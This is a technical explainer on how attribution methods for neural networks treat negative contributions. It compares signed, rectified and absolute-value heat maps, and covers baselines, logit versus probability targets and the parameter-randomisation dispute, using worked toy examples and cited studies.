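# Signed, rectified and absolute-value contributions in attribution methods

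## What keeping the sign, rectifying and taking absolute values each do to a contribution

Attribution methods give each part of a model's input, or each component inside the model, a number for its share in one output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The output may be the score an image classifier gives to the class "greyhound". Engineers use these numbers to find out what a model relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

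A signed contribution is positive if the feature raises the target (the output being explained) and negative if the feature lowers it. For images, contributions are usually shown as a heat map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks features with positive contributions and blue marks features with negative ones.

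Many heat maps contain no negative numbers because the method has either replaced negative contributions with zero (rectification) or kept only their size (the absolute value). Both operations discard information that readers can't recover from the finished map.

### How a method arrives at a contribution

Most of the methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the target changes when one input feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The target is often a logit, the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. A positive gradient at a pixel means that slightly increasing the pixel's value would raise the score. The gradient alone doesn't measure how much the pixel's current value contributes to the score.

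Ancona and colleagues distinguish gradients from contributions with a toy model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to capital in the second investment. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives 105,000 and 10,000, out of a total of 115,000, so the first investment contributes more. This product, gradient times input, is an input's contribution to the model's actual output. Its sign is the opposite of the gradient's when the input is negative.

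Gradient times input fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the product is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

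Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. For feature $i$ of an input $x$, with baseline $x'$ and target $F$, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

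As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the contribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

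Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Features are switched from absent to present one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the target when that feature is switched, taken over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made these values the basis of the explanation method SHAP.

The two approaches can divide the same output differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients assign the full change of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Both divisions add up to 1, however, and this is no accident. Both methods satisfy completeness, the property that the signed contributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

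$$\sum_i c_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

In integrated gradients, the target changes on each small step along the path by the sum over features of the gradient times that feature's step. A feature's contribution is the total of its terms over the path, so the contributions add up to the total change in the target. Papers also use the names "summation-to-delta", "conservation", "efficiency" and "local accuracy" for this property or close relatives of it.

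Completeness gives a contribution a unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that it grounds "the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". The magnitude is the amount of change in the function, and the sign is the direction of that change, for one choice of target and baseline. A pixel with a contribution of −0.2 lowered the score by 0.2 as the input moved from the baseline to the image.

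Gradient times input is usually not complete. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that it is complete only when the model is linear, which is slightly too strict. The equivalences that Ancona and colleagues proved imply that it is also complete, with a zero baseline, for networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU and which have no additive bias terms, though ordinary networks do have them.

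### Two uses of ReLU

Two uses of ReLU are easy to confuse. Inside a network, ReLU is part of the model and acts on activations, the intermediate values of the computation. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. When ReLU is applied to an explanation, it acts on contributions after the model has run, so it doesn't change the prediction.

A ReLU network can still have many negative contributions. For example, a unit with an activation of 2 and a connection to the target with a weight of −1.5 contributes 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The ReLU inside the network leaves the activation unchanged because it is positive, but a ReLU applied to the explanation would turn the −3 into 0.

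Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, applies ReLU to its finished map. The usual justification, given in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, is that the user wants only the parts that contribute to the selected class.

The two uses of ReLU are harder to separate when a method works backwards through the layers, because both then act in the same place. The ordinary gradient is zero at any unit that was off during the forward run, but a negative gradient passes unchanged through a unit that was on. The deconvolutional network, an early visualisation method, instead applies ReLU to the values travelling backwards. Guided backpropagation, a later variant, does both. Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that the last two methods cannot identify a negative influence on the output.

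### Positive part, negative part

Any number $c$ splits into a positive part and a negative part,

$$c^+ = \max(0, c), \qquad c^- = \max(0, -c).$$

The negative part is, despite its name, never negative: for $c = -3$ the parts are $c^+ = 0$ and $c^- = 3$. At least one of the two is always zero. The original number and its magnitude follow from them:

$$c = c^+ - c^-, \qquad |c| = c^+ + c^- .$$

Rectification keeps $c^+$ and discards $c^-$, so it leaves positive contributions unchanged and turns every negative one into 0. A rectified value of 3 means that the contribution was +3, but a rectified value of 0 could have come from 0, −3 or −300. Taking the absolute value keeps the sum $c^+ + c^-$ but not which part was nonzero, so it preserves the size of every contribution and loses only the sign of the nonzero ones. A magnitude of 3 could have come from +3 or −3, and a magnitude of 0 can only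 have come from 0.

Rectifying and taking absolute values therefore each lose information that the pair ($c^+$, $c^-$) keeps. Together, their outputs determine the signed contribution, because $c = 2c^+ - |c|$. Readers can thus recover the signed map from a rectified map and a magnitude map of the same contributions, provided both are on the same scale.

### Four features

Suppose a model computes its score as $3x_A - 3x_B + x_C$ and ignores a fourth feature, $x_D$. Every feature equals 1 in the input and 0 at the baseline, so the score is 1 and the baseline score is 0. The model is linear so that the methods give the same contributions. Ancona and colleagues proved this for gradient times input, integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, which multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its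 average, gives the same numbers if the baseline is used as the average.

| Feature | Signed contribution | Rectified | Magnitude | Score after removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 7 | |

The magnitude column does not distinguish A from B. That is fine for finding the features that move the score most, since removing either one shifts it by 3. But the column is badly wrong as a guide to which features support the class, because removing A lowers the score to −2 and removing B raises it to 4. Someone who deleted the top-ranked features to weaken the prediction could strengthen it instead.

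Rectification distinguishes A from B but not B from D, because B and D are both blank on a rectified map. D is irrelevant to the model, while B lowers the score by as much as A raises it. The blank at B does no harm if the user only wants to see the evidence in favour of the class. But if the user wants to know why the score is only 1 when A alone contributes 3, the map omits the reason, which is B's negative contribution.

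Keeping the sign does not rule out every confusion. Let A and B be two neighbouring patches of an image, and let the method report one number for the region they form. The signed sum is 3 − 3 = 0, the same value that D has. For the region taken as a unit this is correct, since removing both patches leaves the score at 1. But the zero hides two strong effects inside the region, through cancellation, and no later step can separate them. (Separate totals for the positive and negative parts would keep them apart, here 3 and 3.)

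In a nonlinear model, a group's signed sum may not equal the effect of removing the group. Ancona and colleagues define a property, Sensitivity-n, that holds when the contributions of every subset of n features sum to the change in the target when that subset is removed. They prove that none of the methods they studied can satisfy it for all n unless the model behaves linearly. The signed sums match the removal column of the table because the example is linear, and in a deep network the two agree only approximately.

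### Whether the negative numbers deserve keeping

Some researchers have treated negative contributions as mostly noise, which would make the choice between these treatments matter little. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) sorts the literature on negative gradients into three groups. The first, which includes guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, drops negative gradients on the view that they come from deactivated units or belong to other classes. The second lets the treatment depend on the data or handles the two signs separately. It includes the papers on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with a reference. The third, which includes *Guided AbsoluteGrad* itself, keeps the magnitude, on the view that a large negative gradient marks an important feature just as a large positive one does.

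These positions conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Dropping negative values helps to find evidence for one class, while taking magnitudes helps to find the places to which the model is sensitive. Neither use implies that negative values carry no information, and there is direct evidence that they carry some. Ancona and colleagues drew a hundred random subsets of features for each of several subset sizes, then correlated each subset's summed contributions with the change in the target output when they removed that subset. Averaged over a thousand samples from each dataset, including images and film reviews, the correlation came close to one for at least some subset sizes. Covering negatively scored pixels also raised the target output, as expected if the sign is correct. For this reason, the study left absolute-value saliency maps out of its comparison.

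The same experiments also provide the best argument for discarding the sign. On Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a contribution poorly, and their maps were noisy from pixel to pixel. If half the signs are wrong, a signed map may not be more informative than a magnitude map.

Practical results can also favour rectification. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining models that generate text about images, rectifies the gradients of the model's attention weights. In one comparison on the model LLaVA, this raised intersection over union, which measures how well the highlighted region coincides with a reference region, from 24.54 to 33.05. The gain was 2 points on Florence-2 and only 0.65 on PaliGemma. The result is a good reason to rectify when the task is to find the object. But a map can score very well while leaving out the evidence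 against an answer, so the result has little bearing on whether the discarded values affected the output.

### The order of operations

Methods rarely take the magnitude of a single, final number. They add contributions up (over colour channels, over the coordinates of a word's vector, over noisy copies of an image), and it makes a difference whether they add first or discard the sign first. For any two contributions,

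$$|a + b| \le |a| + |b|, \qquad \max(0, a + b) \le \max(0, a) + \max(0, b).$$

When neither contribution opposes the other, it doesn't matter whether they are added before or after taking absolute values or rectifying. A and B do oppose each other, so adding first gives 0 under both operations, while taking absolute values first gives 6 and rectifying first gives 3.

If $P$ is the sum of the positive parts and $N$ is the total size of the negative parts, then $\min(P, N)$ is the amount that cancels in the signed sum. Taking absolute values before summing instead of after inflates the result by $2\min(P, N)$, and rectifying before summing instead of after inflates it by $\min(P, N)$. In the example, $P = 4$ and $N = 3$, so over all four features absolute values give 7 instead of 1 and rectification gives 4 instead of 1.

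SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an input. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half. The signed average is 0, so the smoothed model does not respond to the pixel. The absolute average is 1, which shows that the original model responds strongly to the pixel but not that the response changes direction between copies.

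*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model method for explaining the uncertainty of a classifier that answers medical questions. The method explains the gap between the lower and upper probabilities the classifier gives to an answer, which is a sum of probabilities assigned to sets of answers. It computes a contribution for every coordinate of every token's vector (a token is a word or a piece of one). One version computes these contributions separately for each answer set and adds them across sets with their signs, so that opposite effects cancel. It then drops the signs by combining each token's coordinates into one nonnegative score, the square root of the sum of their squares.

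In the example, a +3 and a −3 from two answer sets cancel to zero if they are at the same coordinate. If they are at different coordinates of one token, they give a score of √18, or about 4.2. Neither treatment is a mistake, but a reader who has only the token score cannot tell which kind of opposing contributions the method has already cancelled.

### Why the totals stop adding up

Completeness requires the four contributions to sum to the score minus the baseline score, which is 1 here. The signed column does, because $P - N = 4 - 3 = 1$. The rectified column sums to $P = 4$ and the magnitude column to $P + N = 7$. The rectified total is too high by $N$ and the magnitude total by $2N$, so both are correct only if there are no negative contributions.

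Rectifying and taking absolute values also distort each contribution's share. A accounts for 3/4 of the rectified total and 3/7 of the magnitude total. Neither fraction is A's share of the score, which is 3 out of 1, or 300 per cent, a figure that makes sense only alongside B's −300 per cent. A nonnegative map can have the correct total and still misstate the individual effects. For example, dividing the rectified values by 4 makes them sum to 1 again, with 0.75 for A and 0.25 for C, but removing A still lowers the score by 3, not 0.75. Some backward-pass rules do something similar at every layer. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes deep Taylor decomposition as a rule that distributes the whole effect to the positive terms and none to the negative ones.

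It is sensible to test the sum before discarding the signs, because the magnitudes alone can't show whether the attribution values are inaccurate. Achara and colleagues compare the signed total over all tokens and coordinates with the actual difference in their target, and use the nonnegative token scores only for ranking. They also found, in controlled examples, that a ranking can be stable even when the attribution values are inaccurate.

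### Where in a method the choice arises

As a method passes back through the layers, it can let negative values through or stop them at every unit. It can also rectify later, when summing inside the model. Grad-CAM sums weighted channels, each a grid of activations for one learned pattern, and then rectifies the result, while some of its successors rectify before the sum. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) argues for rectifying afterwards because each point of the summed map is a Shapley value, and only the sign of that value shows whether the point helped. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested both places and found that keeping only positive gradients, in the sum or in the backward pass, produced maps that no longer depended on the predicted output.

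The sign can also be lost when a method reduces several numbers to one per feature. For a colour pixel, the original saliency method takes the largest absolute gradient among red, green and blue, so gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.5 become 0.9, although their signed sum is −0.2. For a token, the reduction runs over hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Averaging over noisy copies of the input or over a whole dataset can also lose the sign, as can the colour scale of the finished picture.

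The same choice arises when someone ranks contributions, whether to select the important connections inside a model or to grade the explanation itself. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) examines a test that deletes the highest-scoring features, retrains the model and measures the loss in accuracy. If the test deletes two of the four features, ranking by signed score removes A and C, while ranking by magnitude removes A and B.

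## What the sign of a contribution is measured against

The sign of a contribution depends on the quantity the method computes, the baseline it starts from and the output it explains. The same feature of the same image can therefore have a positive contribution in one heat map and a negative one in another without either map being wrong.

### The gradient's sign and the contribution's sign

In gradient times input, a negative input gives a contribution with the opposite sign to the gradient. If a feature has the value −1.5 and a gradient of −2, a gradient map shows it as negative, but its contribution is (−2) × (−1.5) = +3. Negative inputs are common because engineers often shift pixel values to average about zero, and the coordinates of word vectors can have either sign.

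The same distinction applies to hidden units, the units inside a network. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so it cannot show whether the unit raises or lowers the target. Multiplying the activation by the gradient supplies a sign, but the result can be badly wrong. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give the example of a hidden unit $y = x$ that feeds the target $\max(0, y - 1)$, with a baseline of 0. At $x = 1.01$ the target has risen from 0 to 0.01. The gradient there is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1.01, about a hundred times the whole change in the output. (The paper prints an input just below 1, where the gradient would be zero, but the example needs one just above.)

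They add that the example can be extended to give a wrong sign. One way is to make the target $-2y + 3\max(0, y - 1)$. At $y = 2$ the target is −4 + 3 = −1, down from its baseline value of 0. But its slope there is −2 + 3 = +1, so gradient times activation gives +2.

Their alternative, conductance, applies integrated gradients to hidden units. For a unit $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

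with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. On each small step from the baseline to the input, the method multiplies the target's gradient with respect to the unit by the amount the unit changes, then adds up the products. This gives 0.01 in the first example and −1 in the second. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the change in the target, and here the layer has only one unit.

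An earlier measure, internal influence, averages the gradient with respect to the unit but leaves out the unit's change. If the target equals the unit and the unit goes from 0 to −1, internal influence is +1 and conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same problem in a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. Over 100 inputs, they correlated each measure with the change in the score when they removed one filter (a unit that responds to a short word pattern). The average correlation was 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for internal influence. They trace the negative correlation to the word vectors, whose values are mostly negative in this network.

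Gradient times activation did even better in that test, at 0.99. The paper calls this partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That is fair, but the result also suggests that errors like those in the constructed examples were rare in this network, at least for predicting the effect of removing a single filter. Conductance was better for selecting filters that distinguish image classes. Classifiers using only a few top-ranked filters reached 69 per cent accuracy with conductance and 57 per cent with gradient times activation, although the gap shrank to about three points with more filters.

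### The baseline

Let the model be $f(x) = x$ and the input 0.5. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its contribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The contribution is therefore +0.5 against a baseline of 0 and −0.5 against a baseline of 1.

In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the contribution of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so its sign flips when the baseline $x'_i$ moves from one side of the feature's value to the other. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the seemingly obvious formula for the contribution, $w_i x_i$, assumes a baseline of zero. They trained a network to estimate the underlying global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation, then explained its estimate of 15.4 °C for 2022 using several baselines.

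The network's output for the first baseline, the average map for 1850–1880, was 14.1 °C, so the contributions had to add up to +1.3 °C, and the highlighted regions were mostly positive. Its output for the second baseline, the average map for 2070–2100, was 18 °C, so the total was −2.6 °C, and most of the globe was negative. The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stood out in both attribution maps, with opposite signs. The first attribution map shows what made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century, and the second shows what made it cooler than the late twenty-first. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave almost identical attribution maps with the same baseline.

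The baseline also affects which features stand out. Against an all-zero map, the attributions mainly highlighted the tropics and subtropics, and the Himalayas were not a strong contributor. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports a similar effect in the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic flow whose states circle two lobes. Integrated gradients treated the lobes roughly alike when the baseline was at the centre, but when it was on the left lobe, importance was close to zero for nearby states and grew towards the right lobe.

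Some methods have a built-in baseline, so the user doesn't have to choose one. Mamalakis and colleagues note that gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a quantity called relevance back from the output to the input, assume a baseline of zero unless someone modifies them. A feature whose value is zero then gets a contribution of zero. On a temperature map in degrees Celsius, a place at exactly 0 °C would get a contribution of zero, however unusual that temperature was for the place.

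The baseline can also obscure what a doctor or scientist wants to learn from a sign. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients partly by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region. Suppose each extra cubic centimetre adds 2 to the score for "healthy" and a patient's volume is 2.5. The contribution is 2 × (−1) = −2 against a baseline of 3.5, and 2 × 0.5 = +1 against a baseline of 2. The average gradient is +2 in both cases. Its sign shows that a larger hippocampus would favour "healthy", whereas the contribution's sign shows whether this patient's volume favoured "healthy" compared with the baseline.

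Morasso and colleagues recommend separately examining the two factors of integrated gradients, the average gradient and the distance from the baseline. They consider absolute values acceptable for finding the main features in ordinary computer vision, but unsuitable for biomedical work, where the direction of an effect matters.

Their preferred baseline is the nearest point at which the classifier is undecided between two classes. In their synthetic experiments, this baseline made the contributions positive, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. In a linear model, this happens because the nearest undecided point differs from the input by a multiple of the weights, so if the target is the predicted class, each contribution is a positive multiple of $w_i^2$. The contributions are then all positive because of the choice of baseline, and some could be negative with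 a different one. In the hippocampus example, this baseline would also remove the information about direction from the contribution and leave it in the average gradient.

### The logit and the probability

A classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. A feature can therefore raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, if it raises other classes' logits more. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. They introduced the idea while studying why pixels on the target object itself can get negative contributions. If $\xi_s$ is the amount that a feature adds to the logit of class $s$, the feature is a weak positive contributor to class $t$ when

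$$1 < e^{\xi_t} < \mathbb{E}_{s \neq t}\left[e^{\xi_s}\right].$$

The first inequality means that the feature raises the logit of class $t$. The expectation on the right is an average over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. The paper's Theorem 2 states that such a feature contributes negatively to the probability of class $t$.

The proof starts from the fact that adding $\xi_s$ to a logit multiplies its exponential by $e^{\xi_s}$. A class's probability falls if its exponential grows by a smaller factor than the total does, and the total's factor is a weighted average of the factors for all classes. Removing the target's own term from that average doesn't change the comparison, so the target's factor can be compared with the weighted average over the other classes.

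Suppose three classes have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.33, and a feature adds 0.5, 2 and 0 to their logits. The exponential for the first class is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$. The other two classes have equal weight, so the average of their exponentials is $(e^2 + e^0)/2 = 4.19$. Since 1.65 lies between 1 and 4.19, the feature is a weak positive contributor to the first class. That class's probability falls to 1.65/(1.65 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.16, so the feature contributes +0.5 to its logit and −0.17 to its probability. The third class's probability falls further, to 0.10, although the feature contributes nothing to its logit.

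The weights also affect the sign. If the second class had started with a logit of −6 and the others with 0, its probability would already have been close to zero, and the same feature would have raised the first class's probability from 0.50 to 0.62. The sign of the feature's contribution to the probability therefore depends on how the rest of the image affects the competing classes' logits.

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for small proportional changes in a feature. For ordinary gradients the rule has the same form,

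$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_r p_r\frac{\partial z_r}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

where $z_r$ is the logit of class $r$ and $p_r$ its probability. A small increase in the feature raises the probability of class $t$ only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes.

The sign of a single logit's contribution can also change without affecting the model's predictions, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but can alter the logits' gradients arbitrarily. In the three-class example, if every logit falls by an extra 1 when the feature is present, the feature's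 logit contributions become −0.5, +1 and −1. The first contribution changes sign, although the probabilities stay the same for every input.

Logit maps can still be useful in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the logit gradients of trained networks are well structured, and suggest that these gradients reflect how typical an image is of its class. Training that strengthened this link improved the gradient maps. But typicality is a different question from why the model chose that class over the others.

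Arbitrary shifts also occur in real language models. The raw logit of GPT-2's target token is about −100, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that explaining this number with layer-wise relevance propagation inverts the relevance. The method distributes the total it is given, which here is mostly a meaningless offset. The paper instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses the difference between two tokens' logits. Both remove the shift, but the average gives every token equal weight, including those the model has ruled out, so the sign of a centred contribution can still differ from the sign of the change in probability. In the example with the −6, the centred contribution to the first class is 0.5 − 0.83 = −0.33, even though that class's probability rises.

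The choice of target changes rankings as well as signs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares explanations of the same output token by its logit, its log-probability and its probability. The rank correlations between the three rankings of the prompt's tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest was between log-probability and probability, which is surprising because their gradients at any one input differ only by a positive factor. The rankings presumably differ because the attributions combine gradients from several inputs, and that factor varies between inputs.

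### Explaining one class against the others

Class-contrastive explanations build the comparison into the target. Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed one in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated and extended the experiments. The method subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' contributions from those of the target class:

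$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}} .$$

For gradients, this is the softmax rule above in another form. Separating the target's own term from the average gives $p_t(1 - p_t)$ times the weighted contrast, so the contrast has the same sign as the probability's gradient. A user can therefore get the contrast's sign by explaining the probability instead of the logit.

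In the three-class example, the other classes have weights of 0.88 and 0.12 once the feature is present, so the first class's contrast is 0.5 − 0.88 × 2 = −1.26. A simpler version, max contrast, subtracts only the strongest competitor and gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

Eriksson and colleagues tested the weighted version on a bird classifier, using images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the image regions where a map was positive, or only those where it was negative, and blurred the rest. They then measured each species' share of the top two species' combined probability. The runner-up's share started at 0.288. With Grad-CAM maps of the logit, keeping the positive regions raised it to 0.461, but keeping the negative regions also raised it, to 0.402. With the contrastive maps, keeping the positive regions raised it to 0.759 and keeping the negative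 regions lowered it to 0.199, so both signs matched the direction of the change.

The logit result is weaker evidence against the logit maps than it looks, because blurring much of an image may push both shares towards one half. The reviewers also remark that a method that explains the probability was likely to do better on a test scored by probability. The contrastive maps' advantage nearly disappeared for the positive regions when one class dominated. On images where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the top class's share at 0.981 with the logit maps and 0.979 with the contrastive ones.

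To obtain these maps, the reviewers had to remove the ReLU from Grad-CAM and the absolute value from FullGrad. Suppose a region contributes −1 to the target's logit and −3 to its only competitor's. The contrast is +2, because the region lowers the competitor's logit more. Rectifying the contributions before subtracting gives 0 − 0 = 0, and taking their absolute values first gives 1 − 3 = −2, which has the wrong sign. Even without its absolute value, FullGrad produced entirely negative maps until the reviewers normalised them, and after such normalisation the boundary between red and blue no longer marks a contribution of zero.

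### What the later treatment does to these signs

The table applies rectification and absolute values to the simple model and to the three-class feature, with the first class as the target.

| What the contribution is measured against | Signed | Rectified | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ at 0.5, baseline 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f(x) = x$ at 0.5, baseline 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First class's logit | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
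| The same logit, shifted by −1 when the feature is present | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First class's logit minus the second's | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First class's probability | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

Rectification can keep a feature under one reference and delete it under another. Rectifying the two climate maps would keep most of what stood out in the map measured against 1850–1880 and erase most of the map measured against 2070–2100. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same effect in class activation maps, which sum a network's channels, weighted by a class's weights. Subtracting a constant from every class's weights can turn positive weights negative and make highlighted regions vanish without changing the class probabilities.

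Taking the absolute value keeps the feature in every row, but the result is 0.5 in four of the six rows, so a reader cannot tell that the sign has changed. Max contrast is an extreme case. Eriksson and colleagues observe that its maps for the two most likely classes are exact inverses, so taking absolute values gives the same map for both classes.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist so that studies state the assumptions behind their contributions, including the baseline. When two signed maps disagree, a reader can at least tell that the settings differ, but with magnitude maps the written description may be the only way to tell.

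## Absolute values in the finished heat map and in averages over many inputs

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. It starts from a linear model, $S = w^\top I + b$, in which the absolute value of each weight measures how much the score changes when that pixel changes. Near a given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the score. The saliency map therefore gives each pixel the absolute value of its gradient or, for a colour pixel, the largest absolute value among its three channels.

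Magnitude suited their purpose of finding the object, because they expected the pixels where a small change moves the score most to lie on it. A segmentation program then separated the object from the background, using the top 5 per cent of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30 per cent as a sample of the background's. This gave an error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although they had trained their network only on class labels, not object positions.

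The sign of a gradient is little help in that task. It shows whether a pixel should be brighter or darker, so a white dog on dark grass and a black dog on snow could give opposite signs even if the dog matters for the same reason in both. *A matter of attitude* (2023) notes that researchers often keep the sign for MNIST but not for ImageNet photographs. MNIST's handwritten digits are always light on a black background, so the sign probably has a more consistent meaning there.

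Researchers later also took absolute values of integrated gradients and gradient times input. The signs of those contributions do have a meaning, and discarding them led to a dispute about whether the methods explain the model at all.

### The parameter-randomisation test

The parameter-randomisation test checks whether an explanation changes when random weights replace the ones a model has learned. A heat map that stays the same is useless for debugging, because it doesn't depend on anything the model learned. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers step by step, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the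 pixels of each map by value and compares the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They found that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, replied in *A Note About* (2018). They repeated the test for that method on 50 MNIST images and attributed the workshop paper's result to two choices in its analysis. The workshop paper took absolute values before computing the correlation, and it included pixels whose contribution is zero whatever the model does.

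Those zeros come from the baseline. Because integrated gradients multiply by a pixel's distance from it, a black baseline gives every black pixel exactly zero. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. In a map of magnitudes they all tie for last place, both before and after randomisation, and this agreement alone produces a high correlation. If a share $q$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining magnitudes are unrelated, the rank correlation in a large map is about

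$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ this is 0.86, in line with the simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, who got more than 0.8 from random positive vectors. For $q = 0.8$ it is 0.98, so two maps that share only their black pixels would score as almost identical on the test.

Keeping the signs removes this effect without excluding any pixels. The zeros then rank between the positive and negative contributions. If the other pixels are equally likely to rank above or below the zeros, agreement about the zeros adds nothing to the correlation. In the experiment, the signed correlation fell to 0.0.

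When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but excluded the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, then levelled off near 0.4. It didn't reach zero because the maps from before and after randomisation are both multiplied by the same input. To check this, they multiplied the input by random vectors and correlated the magnitudes of the results. This gave 0.424, so the remaining similarity was about what the input alone would produce.

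A linear model with four pixels and a black baseline shows how this happens.

| Pixel value | Trained weight | Contribution | Random weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | +5 | −0.6 | −6 |
| 10 | −0.4 | −4 | −0.3 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

The two sets of weights are unrelated, but the magnitudes fall in the same order in both contribution columns because the bright pixels dominate. The rank correlation between the columns is 1 for the magnitudes and −0.2 for the signed contributions.

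### The reply, and what each side established

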